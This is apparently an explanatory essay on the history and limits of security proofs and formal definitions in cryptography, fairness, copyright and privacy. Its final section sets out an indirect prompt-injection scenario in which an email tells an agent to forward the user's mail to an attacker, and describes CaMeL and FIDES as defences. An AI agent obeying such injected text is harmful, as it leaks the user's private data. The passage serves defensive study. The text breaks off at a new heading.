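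An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of equation. In SIDH, Bob starts from a public curve, takes a secret walk from one curve to the next, and publishes the curve where he ends up. In the smallest of SIKE's four versions, he takes 137 steps with three choices at each, which gives about 10⁶⁵ possible walks. The best known general attack needed around 2¹⁰⁸ operations.

Alice takes her own walk. Bob also has to publish where his walk carries two particular points of the starting curve, so that she can combine her walk with his. Castryck and Decru (2023) showed in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that these two points let Eve check her guesses a little at a time. She guesses Bob's first step or two and uses the points to construct a two-dimensional object from her guess. The object splits into two curves if the guess is right, by a theorem that Ernst Kani published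 in 1997, and almost never splits otherwise. Once she finds the right guess, she moves on to the next step, so she needs a few hundred tests instead of 10⁶⁵.

The first version of the program took up to an hour to break the smallest SIKE parameter set, and a later one took ten minutes on a single processor core. The largest parameter set took a little over three hours. The SIKE team now tells people on its website not to use SIKE.

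The proof behind the transformation is still correct, but its condition is false. The assumption was also less well tested than it looked. SIKE needed finding a secret walk between two curves to stay hard even when Bob publishes the two extra points. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, writes that these points had always been a concern. The problem may still be hard without them, and Castryck and Decru note that their attack doesn't apply to several other schemes based on such walks. Kani's theorem was 14 years old when Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH, and nobody connected the two for another 11 years.

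### Weaknesses that nobody has published

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but that they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, and they are withholding their methods.

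Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed part of this. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery is new, valid and about algorithms "currently in use". Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Nobody has said publicly how much easier the attacks become.

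In a post quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says he was briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings don't break RSA with 2,048-bit keys, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026). Both could be right, since a problem can become easier and still be too hard to solve at the usual key length.

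If the weaknesses do concern a problem like RSA's, every proof that assumes the problem is hard is still valid but protects less than people thought. Messages Alice has already sent are also at risk, even if she switches to a new scheme, because Eve may have recorded the ciphertexts. The US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

### Treating a hash function as random

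Many practical schemes use a hash function, and their proofs often treat it as a *random oracle*. This is an imaginary trusted party that answers each new question with fresh random bits and gives the same answer if the question is repeated. The proofs for Fiat and Shamir's single-message method and for ML-KEM both rely on a random oracle. A real hash function is a short public program, so anyone can read it or build it into another program.

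Ran Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998) that the difference can destroy a scheme's security. They took a secure signature scheme and added a strange rule. Before signing a message, Bob's software runs the message as a program, with the message's own text as input. If the output matches the hash of that text, the software publishes Bob's private key.

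If the hash is truly random and 256 bits long, any given program has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of predicting the hash of its own text, so the rule almost never applies and the scheme is provably secure. With a real hash function, Eve can ask Bob to sign the hash function's own code. When that code runs on its own text, it outputs the hash of that text, so the rule applies and Bob's software publishes the key. With more work, the three built a single scheme that is secure with a random oracle and insecure with every efficient hash function.

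They couldn't agree on what the result implied, so the paper ends with three separate conclusions. Goldreich would accept a proof in this model as a sanity check at most, while Halevi still saw value in it for practical schemes. Nobody would add such a rule to a real product. For the next 27 years, every known failure of the Fiat-Shamir method involved a protocol designed to fail.

In 2025, *How to Prove False Statements*, by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, described an attack on a standard protocol. The protocol lets a prover convince others that a program produced a certain output. As in many SNARKs, a hash picks the random points at which the verifier tests equations. Roughly, the cheating prover picks a program that computes the same hash while it runs. The program can then compute which point the verifier will test, and the prover can make a false equation hold there.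 The attack works for any hash function. The paper also shows how to rewrite any program so that it behaves exactly as before, but a cheating prover can "prove" that it gives any output the prover chooses.

The practical importance of this attack is less clear. It works only if the verifier accepts a program the attacker has prepared and the proof system can handle a program complicated enough to compute the hash. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, calls the result exciting in theory but the situation highly contrived, and doubts that it will lead to real attacks. The blog post *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) calls the idealized models "bogus" because they sometimes make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure. At the least, a proof that a protocol is secure with a random hash no longer rules out failure in a protocol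 designed in good faith.

### A wrong proof in an international standard

Authenticated encryption has to hide Alice's messages and let Bob detect any ciphertext she didn't write. OCB2, which Phillip Rogaway published in 2004, came with proofs of both properties, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that Eve needs only one ciphertext of a suitable message to make a forgery that Bob will accept. Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata soon extended the attack to read messages, if Eve can get other ciphertexts decrypted. The four published their results as *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2019).

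The security argument for OCB2 had two parts. First, one of its components is secure as long as nobody uses it in two different modes with the same settings. Second, OCB2 is secure if the component is. The theorem about the component was right, but the argument mistakenly applied it to OCB2, whose treatment of the last block of a message can break the theorem's condition. The attacks don't work on the earlier and later versions, OCB1 and OCB3.

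The error was in the proof, not in the underlying block cipher or the definition, which ruled out exactly the forgeries that Inoue and Minematsu produced. For 14 years, the published proof had given people a reason not to look for such forgeries.

### Invisible counterfeit money

Zcash's first SNARK came from a research paper that modified an earlier scheme. The modified version had no full security proof of its own and relied largely on its similarity to the original. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, noticed that the system's public setup data included extra numbers that honest users never needed. A cheater could use them to turn a valid proof of one statement into an accepted proof of a false one, and so create money from nothing.

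The company told almost nobody. It removed the flaw in October 2018, in the same upgrade that made the proofs smaller, and disclosed it in February 2019. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but such evidence would have been hard to find. Only soundness had failed. The proofs were still zero-knowledge, so a forged payment would have looked just like a real one.

Programmers can also introduce flaws when they implement a sound scheme. Some implementations of the Fiat-Shamir method, for example, left the statement being proved out of the hash. A cheating prover could then see the challenges first and choose a false statement to fit them.

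### Proofs that say little about real keys

Cryptographers call a reduction *loose* if it takes far longer to solve the hard problem than the attacker takes to break the scheme.

In a simple RSA signature scheme, Bob hashes a document to a number and applies his private exponent to it. The reduction uses a forger, Eve, to solve the RSA problem. It must put the problem in the hash of one document, and it succeeds only if Eve forges a signature on that document. If Eve runs for t steps, she might hash about t documents, so the reduction picks the right one about once in t attempts. Solving the problem then takes about t attempts of t steps each, or t² steps in total.

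Suppose that solving the RSA problem with 1,024-bit keys takes 2⁸⁰ steps, a common estimate. The theorem then guarantees that t² is at least 2⁸⁰, so t is at least 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in a day. To guarantee that a forger needs at least 2⁸⁰ steps, Bob would need a key of about 5,000 bits. In 2000, Jean-Sébastien Coron found a better reduction that loses only a factor of about the number of documents Bob signs. If Bob signs a billion documents, the guarantee rises to about 2⁵⁰ steps.

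Nobody knows how to forge these signatures faster than by breaking RSA, so the scheme may be more secure than its loose proof guarantees. But Sanjit Chatterjee, Alfred Menezes and Palash Sarkar pointed out in 2011 that a loose proof can also reflect a real attack. Suppose a million people each use a random 80-bit key to authenticate messages. By a hybrid argument, attacking at least one of them successfully is at most about a million times easier than attacking a particular one. If everyone has authenticated the same message, Eve can try keys on it until the result matches anybody's. She expects to succeed after about 2⁶⁰ attempts instead of 2⁸⁰.

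Attacks can also look different at real key lengths. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum attack on the kind of problem that ML-KEM relies on. (It is unrelated to the weaknesses announced in December.) For a problem of size n, the attack's running time grows roughly like n to the power log n, far more slowly than people had expected. With ML-KEM's n of 256, that formula taken literally gives only 2⁶⁴ steps, but it leaves out constants in the exponent. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest version of ML-KEM. Previously known attacks need far fewer operations and are still infeasible. The group expects improvements, however, and recommends using the highest security level an application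 can support.

Differential privacy has a similar problem when ε is large.

### The argument over "provable security"

*Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), by the elliptic-curve mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, started a long quarrel over security proofs. They wrote that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is "often of limited relevance" to cryptography. In their view, the word "proof" led people to expect certainty from results that depend on unproved assumptions, idealized hash functions and loose reductions.

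One of Koblitz and Menezes's main examples was OAEP, the padding method for RSA. In 1994 its designers published a proof that many people took to cover chosen-ciphertext attacks. In 2000 Victor Shoup noticed that the proof didn't cover an attacker who keeps asking for decryptions after seeing the challenge ciphertext. Other researchers soon proved that OAEP with RSA is secure against such attackers, but with a much looser reduction. In a later paper, Koblitz and Menezes put typical parameters into the security theorem for a well-known pseudorandom generator and found that it guaranteed security only against attackers with a negative running time.

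Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such a claim. He accused Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical mistakes and of misunderstanding a quarter of a century of theoretical research. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007). He thought theorists and practitioners both tended to overlook what a security theorem means for a real application.

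Koblitz and Menezes were right that people trusted proofs they hadn't checked. A proof can even make a system less safe. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk proposed HMQV, a more efficient version of an existing key exchange, and dropped a check on incoming public keys because his proof seemed to show it was unnecessary. Menezes found a mistake in the proof and showed that some versions of the protocol were open to attacks that the check would have stopped. OCB2 also fits Koblitz and Menezes's complaint, although it was broken years after they made it.

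But none of this is a good reason to go back to designing ciphers without proofs. There was little evidence that the knapsack schemes were secure except that attacks on them had failed, and when they were broken, no theorem showed which parts of the design could be saved. When SIKE was broken, cryptographers knew that the assumption had failed and the transformation had not, so schemes that used a similar transformation with other assumptions could remain in use. Shoup and Menezes found mistakes in proofs by reading them closely, which they could do only because someone had stated exactly what was supposed to be true. Goldreich's side had the stronger argument about method, though Koblitz and Menezes were right about how people were using it.

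### What a computer can check

A *proof assistant* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It would have rejected the OCB2 proof, because passing the check would have required a proof that the component's condition always held. In 2024 José Bacelar Almeida and colleagues used a proof assistant to check the chosen-ciphertext security proof for ML-KEM, and connected the proof to two implementations. This approach catches many mistakes in proofs and some in code.

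This kind of work used to take a lot of labor. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

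Each of those proofs covers only what its theorem states. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is far more than testing can show, because tests try only some of those inputs. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a program without memory errors can still send Alice's password to the wrong person.

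Proof assistants also can't verify that a proof's assumptions are true. The attack on SIKE would have worked even if a machine had checked every line of its security proof. Likewise, if a theorem models the hash function as random, a machine-checked proof of it still depends on that assumption.

Somebody also has to decide whether the theorem is the right one. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post about cryptographic attacks that Claude had found, warns that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to the theorem's wording, and that checking the wording often takes a human expert. Some attacks are much easier to verify. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that Claude found on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Anyone can run the code against a weakened version of HAWK for a few hours and see whether it recovers the key,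 whereas no single run can show that a scheme is secure.

The Wi-Fi standard WPA2 was broken despite a correct security proof. In 2005 researchers proved that its procedure for agreeing on keys kept the key secret and confirmed who was taking part. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could trick a device into reinstalling a key it was already using, which reset a counter that must never repeat. The device then encrypted new data with the same random-looking string as before, the mistake that makes a one-time pad insecure. The key stayed secret and the participants were who they claimed to be, so the attack didn't contradict the 2005 proof, which had no condition about installing a key only once.

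## Why did these definitions succeed, and did the method work for fairness and copyright?

Schemes with security proofs still break, but cryptographers have kept semantic security and zero-knowledge, with some repairs, for about forty years. There are several plausible reasons why these two definitions and differential privacy caught on:

- They limit a harm relative to a baseline, so nobody has to say what a good message or a good statistic would be.
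- They cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet.
- Systems can meet them at a bearable cost.
- They let many systems rest on a few well-studied assumptions.
- Their guarantees hold up when people combine systems.
- Public failures discredited the alternatives.

We can't tell from three successes which of these reasons matter. But some of the same researchers later tried the method on fairness, copyright and data protection law, with more mixed results.

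### How long the definitions took to spread

| Definition | Published | Early wide use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic security | 1982 | 1998, when the main RSA standard added OAEP | 16 |
| Zero-knowledge | 1985 | 2016, when Zcash started | 31 |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | 2016, when Apple announced it for iPhones | 10 |

The dates depend on what counts as wide use. Browsers already padded RSA messages with random bits in the mid-1990s, but the padding had no security proof. Zero-knowledge age checks reached ordinary bank customers only around 2025, and the first census results with differential privacy came out in 2021.

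The main theorem on zero-knowledge dates from 1986, but its graph-colouring proofs were far too slow for practical use, which explains much of the delay in adoption. Differential privacy needed little computation from the start. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) attributes its spread to a guarantee that was rigorous and achievable, whereas earlier researchers had wanted perfect privacy.

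Public failures may also have helped, though zero-knowledge succeeded without one. AOL and Netflix released their data in the same year that Dwork and her co-authors published differential privacy, and Bleichenbacher's attack on the old RSA padding appeared in 1998.

### Treating similar people similarly

In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an advertising network was sorting website visitors into 66 groups, which the bank Capital One used to decide which credit card to show them. Such sorting can steer members of minorities towards worse offers. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a definition to prevent this. Someone first assigns every pair of people x and y a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1, which measures how different they are for the task at hand. A randomized algorithm M is fair if, for every pair,

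difference between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y).

The difference is the largest gap between the two people's chances of any set of outcomes. If Tom and Ann are at distance 0.05 and Tom sees the better card 60% of the time, Ann must see it between 55% and 65% of the time.

Differential privacy is the special case of the fairness definition in which the people are datasets, the distance is ε times the number of records in which they differ, and probabilities are compared by their ratio. The fairness definition also still holds after post-processing, and it doesn't require anyone to trust the bank, because the network sorts people and the bank only states its preferences. An efficient algorithm can then find the fair rule that suits the bank best.

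The hard part is defining the distance d. Differential privacy only requires counting the records that differ, but for a loan, somebody has to decide how similar a nurse with debts is to a builder with no credit history. Dwork and her co-authors called justifying the distance one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organization might supply it. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that the right distance often isn't a simple function of the data an algorithm has, and that judgements about a sample of pairs can't guarantee fairness for every pair. Most of the disagreement about what is fair therefore becomes disagreement about how to define d.

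### Fairness conditions that conflict

Comparing groups doesn't require a distance. The simplest rule is that each group gets good outcomes at the same rate, but a firm can follow it in bad faith. For example, it could interview enough minority candidates by choosing the least qualified ones, then use their results to justify hiring none.

Other group conditions take account of what people go on to do. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to be arrested again. They found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed why both sides could be right. They considered three conditions:

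- *Calibration*: in each group, of the people who get a score of 30%, about 30% are rearrested, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who are rearrested have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who aren't rearrested have the same average score in both groups.

No scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or both groups have the same rate of rearrest. The proof is short. Let the average score be y for people who are rearrested and x for the others, with the same x and y in both groups. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its rearrest rate p, so

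p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p).

If the rates are 50% and 20%, then x must equal both 1 − y and (1 − y)/4. That is possible only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

The same conflict arises when a program only flags people or doesn't. Suppose that in both groups 80% of its flags are correct and it misses 20% of the people who are later rearrested:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
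|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms among those not rearrested | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

Among people who won't be rearrested, those in group 1 are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group 2. A better program could reduce both rates, but as long as it makes mistakes, it can't equalize them without giving up one of the other two equalities. Alexandra Chouldechova proved similar results independently.

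The three definitions of secure encryption turned out to be equivalent after some repairs. The fairness conditions can't be repaired in the same way, because they conflict even when they only have to hold approximately. Human judges face the same conflict. Kleinberg and his co-authors didn't recommend which condition to give up. That choice depends on who should bear the harm from mistakes, which mathematics can't determine.

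### Fair parts, unfair whole

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, asked what happens when several fair systems operate together. Suppose Tom and Ann are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement half the time. A grocery service bids for Ann 80% of the time and for Tom 20%, which is fair by its own measure because she is more likely to order. If the grocery service always outbids the employer, the chances of seeing the job advertisement are

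- Tom: 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%
- Ann: 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

Both advertisers behaved fairly, but Ann sees the job only a quarter as often. Dwork and Ilvento proved that this can happen whatever rule decides between competing bids. Other researchers have seen the effect in a real ad campaign, which was meant to be neutral but reached fewer women because advertisers pay more to reach them.

The employer could respond by bidding more for women in general. But if the grocery service bids most for new mothers, the extra advertisements go to other women. The totals for men and women may then match, even though new mothers still don't see the job.

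The platform can fix the problem by choosing one advertiser at random and letting only that one bid. Tom and Ann would each see the job 25% of the time, but the platform would show fewer advertisements overall. This works only because one platform controls all the bidding.

Repeated decisions of the same kind cause a milder problem. Suppose every college admits one student with probability 20% and another with probability 10%, and the distance between the students is 0.1, so each college is fair. If both apply to five colleges that decide independently, their chances of getting into at least one are 67% and 41%, a gap of 26 percentage points. With independent decisions, the gap cannot exceed the number of colleges times the distance, much as privacy losses add up. In the advertising case, Tom and Ann were at distance 0 for the job, so no such sum limits the gap between them.

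### Predictions that pass every test

A later definition stays closer to cryptography. Suppose a hospital's program says that a patient has a 70% chance of surviving five years. The patient will either survive or not, so it's unclear what would make the 70% correct. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines a game to test such predictions. An auditor gets a patient's file with either the real outcome or a simulated one, drawn using the program's predicted probability. The program passes if no auditor in a chosen class can tell the two apart with an advantage of more than ε.

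If auditors can also see the prediction, passing this security game is essentially equivalent to satisfying *multicalibration*, a fairness condition that requires predictions to be calibrated in many overlapping groups at once, such as older women or smokers with diabetes. A program can meet this condition efficiently. A developer looks for an auditor who can tell real outcomes from made-up ones, uses that auditor's test to correct the predictions, and repeats. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so the number of rounds is at most proportional to 1/ε².

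Auditors who can ask the program about patients of their own choosing are much harder to satisfy. Under a plausible assumption about a counting problem, a program that passes their tests may need to be far more complex than the auditors. Dwork and her co-authors took this as an argument for giving auditors of court risk scores the same access, since it lets them run stronger tests.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists later uses of multicalibration outside fairness, including in complexity theory and in adapting predictions to new populations. Multicalibration is only partly successful as a definition of fairness. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can distinguish the two groups. A program that predicts 50% for everyone passes, although it is wrong about every patient. The game also uses past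 outcomes as its standard, so if police arrest people in one district more often for the same behaviour, accurate predictions of arrest will reflect that difference. Because the predictions are calibrated, they must usually violate one of Kleinberg's other two conditions.

### Copyright as a kind of privacy

Copyright looks like a better fit, because the harm is easier to describe. A model trained on a poem shouldn't reproduce it. In US law, copying requires both access to the original and substantial similarity to it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a definition on this. For each copyrighted work C, they compare the model with a "safe" model trained without access to C. The model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt, no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be from the safe model. In particular,

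Pr[model copies C] ≤ 2ᵏ × Pr[safe model copies C].

This has the same form as differential privacy, with 2ᵏ in place of eᵋ. But it limits what the model writes, not what it stores, and a much larger k is acceptable. Twenty leaked bits could reveal a whole diagnosis, but if the safe model would write a given poem with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, a k of 20 raises that to at most 2⁻²⁸⁰.

Their method doesn't need added noise. The developer splits the training data so that each work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the lower of its two probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1. Suppose each model outputs a different memorized poem half the time, but the two are otherwise identical. Each poem has probability 0 in the model that never saw it, so the combined model never outputs either poem. All other outputs keep their relative frequencies,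 and k is at most 1.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a near access-free model can still let people copy its training data word for word, for example through repeated prompts. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. A model that has stored a book might give the correct bit of its text 53.6% of the time. That satisfies the definition with k = 0.1, because 2^0.1 × 0.5 = 0.536. But a user who asks for each bit 5,000 times and takes the majority answer can recover practically the whole book.

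One prompt can be enough to defeat the two-model method. Suppose the training program also stores a table that links a summary of each book to its full text. Given the summary, the model that saw the book recites it with probability 1 and gives every other text probability 0. The other model gives the book some tiny probability. The lower of the two models' probabilities is 0 for every text except the book, so rescaling raises the book's probability to 1. The theorem still holds, because the method's k depends on the prompt and is enormous for this one.

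Cohen's models are contrived, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. Lawyers objected instead that a person who copied a work from one source can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from another.

Cohen's replacement compares what a user does with the real model to what the same user would do in a "clean room", with a model trained without the work or anything derived from it. The definition requires that if users would copy in the clean room with probability at most β, they copy with the real model with probability at most κ, however many prompts they use. Cohen proved that differentially private training meets this requirement with κ of about eᵋ × N × β when δ is small enough to ignore, where N is the number of copyrighted works behind the training data.

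The numbers are discouraging. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, someone who accepts a 10% risk needs a β of about three in a billion. (Cohen's figure of one in a million omits the factor e⁵.) Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, but even the user can't check this. The theorem also requires that no two training items derive from the same copyrighted work. Cohen considers that feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for the data used to train a large language model.

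Researchers also disagree about what counts as an attack. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that being able to reconstruct a work from a model doesn't show that the model contains a copy, since an attacker may be using prior knowledge to piece fragments together. It calls for a formal account of copyright attacks, following the example of cryptography and differential privacy.

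### One term from a privacy law

A narrower project, to formalize one concept from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, got further. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, and it mentions "singling out" as one way to identify a person. In *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, Cohen and Nissim (2019) asked what it would mean for a published dataset to prevent singling out.

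Roughly, Eve singles someone out if she can give a description that fits exactly one person in the original data. But she can sometimes do that by luck. In a dataset of 365 random people, "born on March 15" fits exactly one person with probability

365 × 1/365 × (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 37%.

Cohen and Nissim therefore count only descriptions so specific that they would almost never fit anyone in the data by chance. A method is secure if its output doesn't noticeably help Eve find such a description that fits exactly one person.

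K-anonymity fails this test. A k-anonymous table often describes a group of k people in great detail. Eve can add an arbitrary condition that each person meets with probability 1/k, and the combined description then fits exactly one of them about 37% of the time. Differential privacy passes this test. An official EU advisory group had instead concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and that differential privacy "may not".

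The definition doesn't compose. Publishing one exact count is secure, but publishing a modest number of exact counts together may not be. Cohen and Nissim therefore offer it only as a condition that any method of anonymizing data must meet, not as a definition of privacy. That condition is enough to refute a legal claim about k-anonymity.

### Which explanations hold up

Near access-freeness and differential privacy both limit a harm relative to a baseline, so a definition needs more than this form to succeed. It seems to matter more whether people can agree on the baseline and construct it. It is easy to leave out a ciphertext or one person's record, but leaving out a famous poem means finding every quotation and parody of it. Individual fairness requires a measure of distance between people, which depends on a judgement about who deserves the same treatment.

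A successful definition seems to need to cover unknown attacks, since privacy rules that didn't cover them failed one after another. But that isn't enough, because near access-freeness covers every possible output and still leaves out users who ask twice. Relying on a few well-studied assumptions could explain the success of encryption and zero-knowledge, but not of differential privacy, whose basic theorems don't assume that any problem is hard. Public failures aren't enough to produce an agreed definition either. The dispute over COMPAS was as public as the Netflix case, and it left researchers with several conflicting definitions of fairness.

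The amount of computation a definition requires explains when definitions were adopted better than it explains why some failed. Individual fairness, for example, takes little computation once someone supplies a measure of the distance between people. Still, a definition can't spread if nobody can meet it, as happened with the strongest definition of obfuscation.

Composition distinguishes the successful definitions from the others fairly well, with exceptions. Publishers adopted k-anonymity even though it doesn't compose, and the first definition of zero-knowledge didn't compose either. Cryptographers could repair the zero-knowledge definition by adding what the verifier already knows, and Cohen's repair of near access-freeness is similar. Composition may therefore be a better explanation of why a definition lasts than of why people first adopt it.

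These comparisons rest on a few cases, and the three successes are unusual even within their own field. *Towards a Privacy Research Roadmap for the Computing Community* (2016), written ten years after differential privacy was introduced, found that most privacy goals still lacked a precise enough definition.

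## Which worst-case guarantees have been proved about AI systems?

Near access-freeness limits what a model can copy. Other guarantees proved for AI systems hold against every adversary of a stated kind, or cover every harm a designer might have forgotten. Each compares the system with a baseline that people already trust, so its value depends on how trustworthy the baseline is and how much performance the system loses.

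### Small changes to an image

In 2013 researchers found that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give a different answer. Designers proposed defences, and attackers broke most of them, as had happened with ciphers.

In 2019 Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues applied differential privacy to the robustness of image classifiers. Differential privacy requires that the output barely changes when one person's record changes, and robustness requires that it barely changes when a few pixels do. They therefore treated the image as the database and a small change to it as a change to one record. They added random noise to the image and averaged the classifier's scores over many noisy copies.

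Suppose the noise gives ε = 0.5 for every change up to a certain size, and the average scores are 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". After any such change, "dog" still scores at least 0.8 × e^(−0.5) = 0.49 and "cat" at most 0.1 × e^0.5 = 0.16, so the answer is still "dog". This holds even if Eve has the classifier's code.

The same year, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter found the exact limit for noise from a bell curve. Their classifier takes a vote among the noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation σ and "dog" gets a share p of the votes, more than half, then no change smaller than

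σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the limit is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Eve's change shifts the bell curve, so the proof asks how well the best statistical test could tell the shifted curve from the original. No larger limit follows from p alone.

They tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. For 49% of the photos, the classifier was right and no change of size up to 0.5 could alter its answer. It was right on 67% of unaltered photos, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. A change of size 0.5 is small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical input,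 it moves each by a third of a step on a 255-step brightness scale. Certifying each photo required classifying 100,000 noisy copies of it.

In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the figure from 49% to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. In 2024 a group that included Lecuyer used the composition theorems of differential privacy to certify classifiers that adapt to each image in several steps. But the guarantee can hold for a wrong answer, and it still covers only changes that are small by some fixed measure. It is therefore of little use for the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, because an attacker can write an entire email for an agent to read.

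### Agents that read untrusted text

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email program. Suppose Alice asks one to summarize her recent messages about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the messages is from Eve and contains an instruction to forward Alice's newest email to Eve. This attack is called *indirect prompt injection*. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example and points out that most defences either train the model to resist such attacks or filter its input. These defences may stop the attack, but they don't guarantee that they will.

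CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, doesn't rely on the model to resist. It keeps Eve's text away from the part that makes decisions:

1. A planning model sees Alice's request but none of her email. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, has them summarized and sends the result to the manager.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary.
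3. An interpreter runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and checks security rules before every use of a tool.

Eve can change the content of the summary, but she can't add a step that sends her an email. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't create a new branch. The guarantee holds for every text Eve could write, even if she completely controls the model that reads it. It assumes that Alice's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the interpreter works correctly. The programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that some features of that language make strong guarantees about information flow hard to prove.

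A fixed program isn't enough if it looks up the manager's address in the messages, because Eve can supply her own address. The interpreter's rules have to prevent this, for example by refusing to send mail to an address from an untrusted source.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels every piece of data to record whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces gets the most cautious combination of their labels. If Ann, Bob and Tom may read one document and Bob, Tom and Alice may read another, only Bob and Tom may read a text based on both. A typical rule allows an important action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. The rule can make an exception for a yes-or-no answer, which carries one bit, too little to contain instructions from Eve.

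The strictest property of this kind is *noninterference*, which means that secret data doesn't affect anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues found it too restrictive, because an agent that had read one secret could hardly use a publicly visible tool again. They proved a weaker property, explicit secrecy, under which the agent can't pass secrets to outsiders directly but can still reveal them through its choices. If the agent writes to a clinic when Tom's test is positive and to a gym when it is negative, Eve can learn the result by seeing who got a message.

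Their proof also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a form of noninterference for models that make random choices. Roughly, if two runs differ only in data an observer isn't allowed to see, the observer sees the same things with the same probabilities, except that the hidden data may affect whether the program ever finishes.

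### What the protection costs

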